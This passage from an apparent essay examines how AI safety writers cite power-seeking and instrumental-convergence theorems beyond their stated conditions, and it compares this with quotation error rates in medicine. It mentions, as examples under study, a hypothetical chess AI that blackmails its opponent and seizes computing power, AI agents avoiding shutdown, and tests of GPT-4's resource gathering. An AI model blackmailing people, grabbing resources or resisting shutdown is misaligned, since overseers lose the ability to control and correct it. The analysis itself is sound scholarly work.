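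Authors may also copy claims from one another without returning to the source. In his 2024 essay, Turner suggests that this happened with the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He guesses that control theorists in the 1950s wrote about minimising cost in their own problems, and that researchers in the 1990s adapted the phrase. In 1996, for example, Michael Littman wrote that the purpose of an agent's actions, in the problems he considered, was to maximise reward. By 2014, Bostrom was writing that the usual methods involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". A description of the problem researchers had set themselves had become a claim about what the trained system wants. However, similar wording does not prove that later authors copied earlier ones.

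A mistake shared by several texts but absent from the original would be better evidence, and the texts in the table do not share one. Two of them differ harmlessly in how they quote Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* ends the quotation with "many intelligent agents", while the 2021 paper ends it with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The longer ending comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, although Turner and colleagues credit the 2012 article.

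Prior belief explains more of the examples, because someone already convinced that power-seeking is optimal has little reason to check whether a theorem covers a particular machine. Omohundro had argued for that conclusion in 2008, long before anyone had a theorem. Clark quotes the field's standard textbook, which Russell co-wrote, on a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and takes over extra computing power. The textbook calls such behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has complained that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for definitive proof. A forum commenter replied that the optimality of power-seeking is a fact supported by economics, markets and biology, and that current AI systems don't show it because they are not yet powerful.

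But a belief that AI is dangerous cannot explain the off-switch examples, because dropping the conditions there makes AI sound safer. In both cases, the theorem without its conditions suits the author's next step, whether that is a warning, a set of tests or a new theorem.

The authority of proof probably adds to this. Clark writes that formal results and measurements move the question of power-seeking "beyond intuition", and Turner and colleagues offer their theorem as an answer to people who suspect the worry comes from projecting human motives onto machines. The theorem does answer that suspicion for their models, but a proof can also make a claim about real systems sound more certain when it supports only part of the claim. These texts cannot show how large the effect is. An experiment could measure it by giving readers the same claim about AI with a reference to either a theorem or an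 informal essay, then asking how confident they are in the claim.

### Quotation errors in other fields

Loose citation is also common in fields unrelated to AI. In 2015 Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies that had checked quotations in medical journals against their sources, and estimated that about 25 per cent of the quotations contained an error. About 12 per cent contained a serious one, meaning roughly that the source does not support the claim. Indirect references, which point to a secondary source instead of the original evidence, accounted for less than a sixth of the problems. This is another reason not to overemphasize citing from citations as an explanation.

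Twelve chosen quotations can't show whether AI safety does better or worse than medicine. A fair comparison would require drawing papers at random from all those that cite a theorem and having two people independently judge whether each citation keeps to the theorem's conditions. With 100 papers and an observed error rate of 25 per cent, the true rate would probably be between about 17 and 34 per cent. The judges would have to agree in advance on whether omitting a condition counts as an error if the paper states it a page later, as Agrawal and colleagues do.

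### Illustration or proof

Many authors would reply that they cite the theorems as illustrations, not as proof. This is sometimes clearly true. Clark derives his main claim from other premises and writes that the literature on convergence enters "only as corroboration of typicality". Turner has defended his theory as a starting point, like the physicist's spherical cow. He argued that once we understand why optimal agents seek power, we can consider which of those reasons also apply to agents that are not optimal.

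A good test of a citation is whether the argument would hold without it. OpenAI's would, because it had good reason, even without a theorem, to check whether GPT-4 could gather resources. The multi-agent result would also hold, because Agrawal and colleagues prove it from conditions they eventually state. Turner's 2022 argument against people who propose simply switching off a misbehaving AI relies much more heavily on his theorem, so it matters there that the theorem has not been linked to trained systems.

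The defence is weaker when readers can't tell from the text that something is an illustration. OpenAI's sentence is a flat assertion followed by three reference numbers, the same form scientists use to cite established facts. OpenAI could have justified its tests equally well by writing that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in some simple models, and that it wanted to find out whether GPT-4 behaved similarly.
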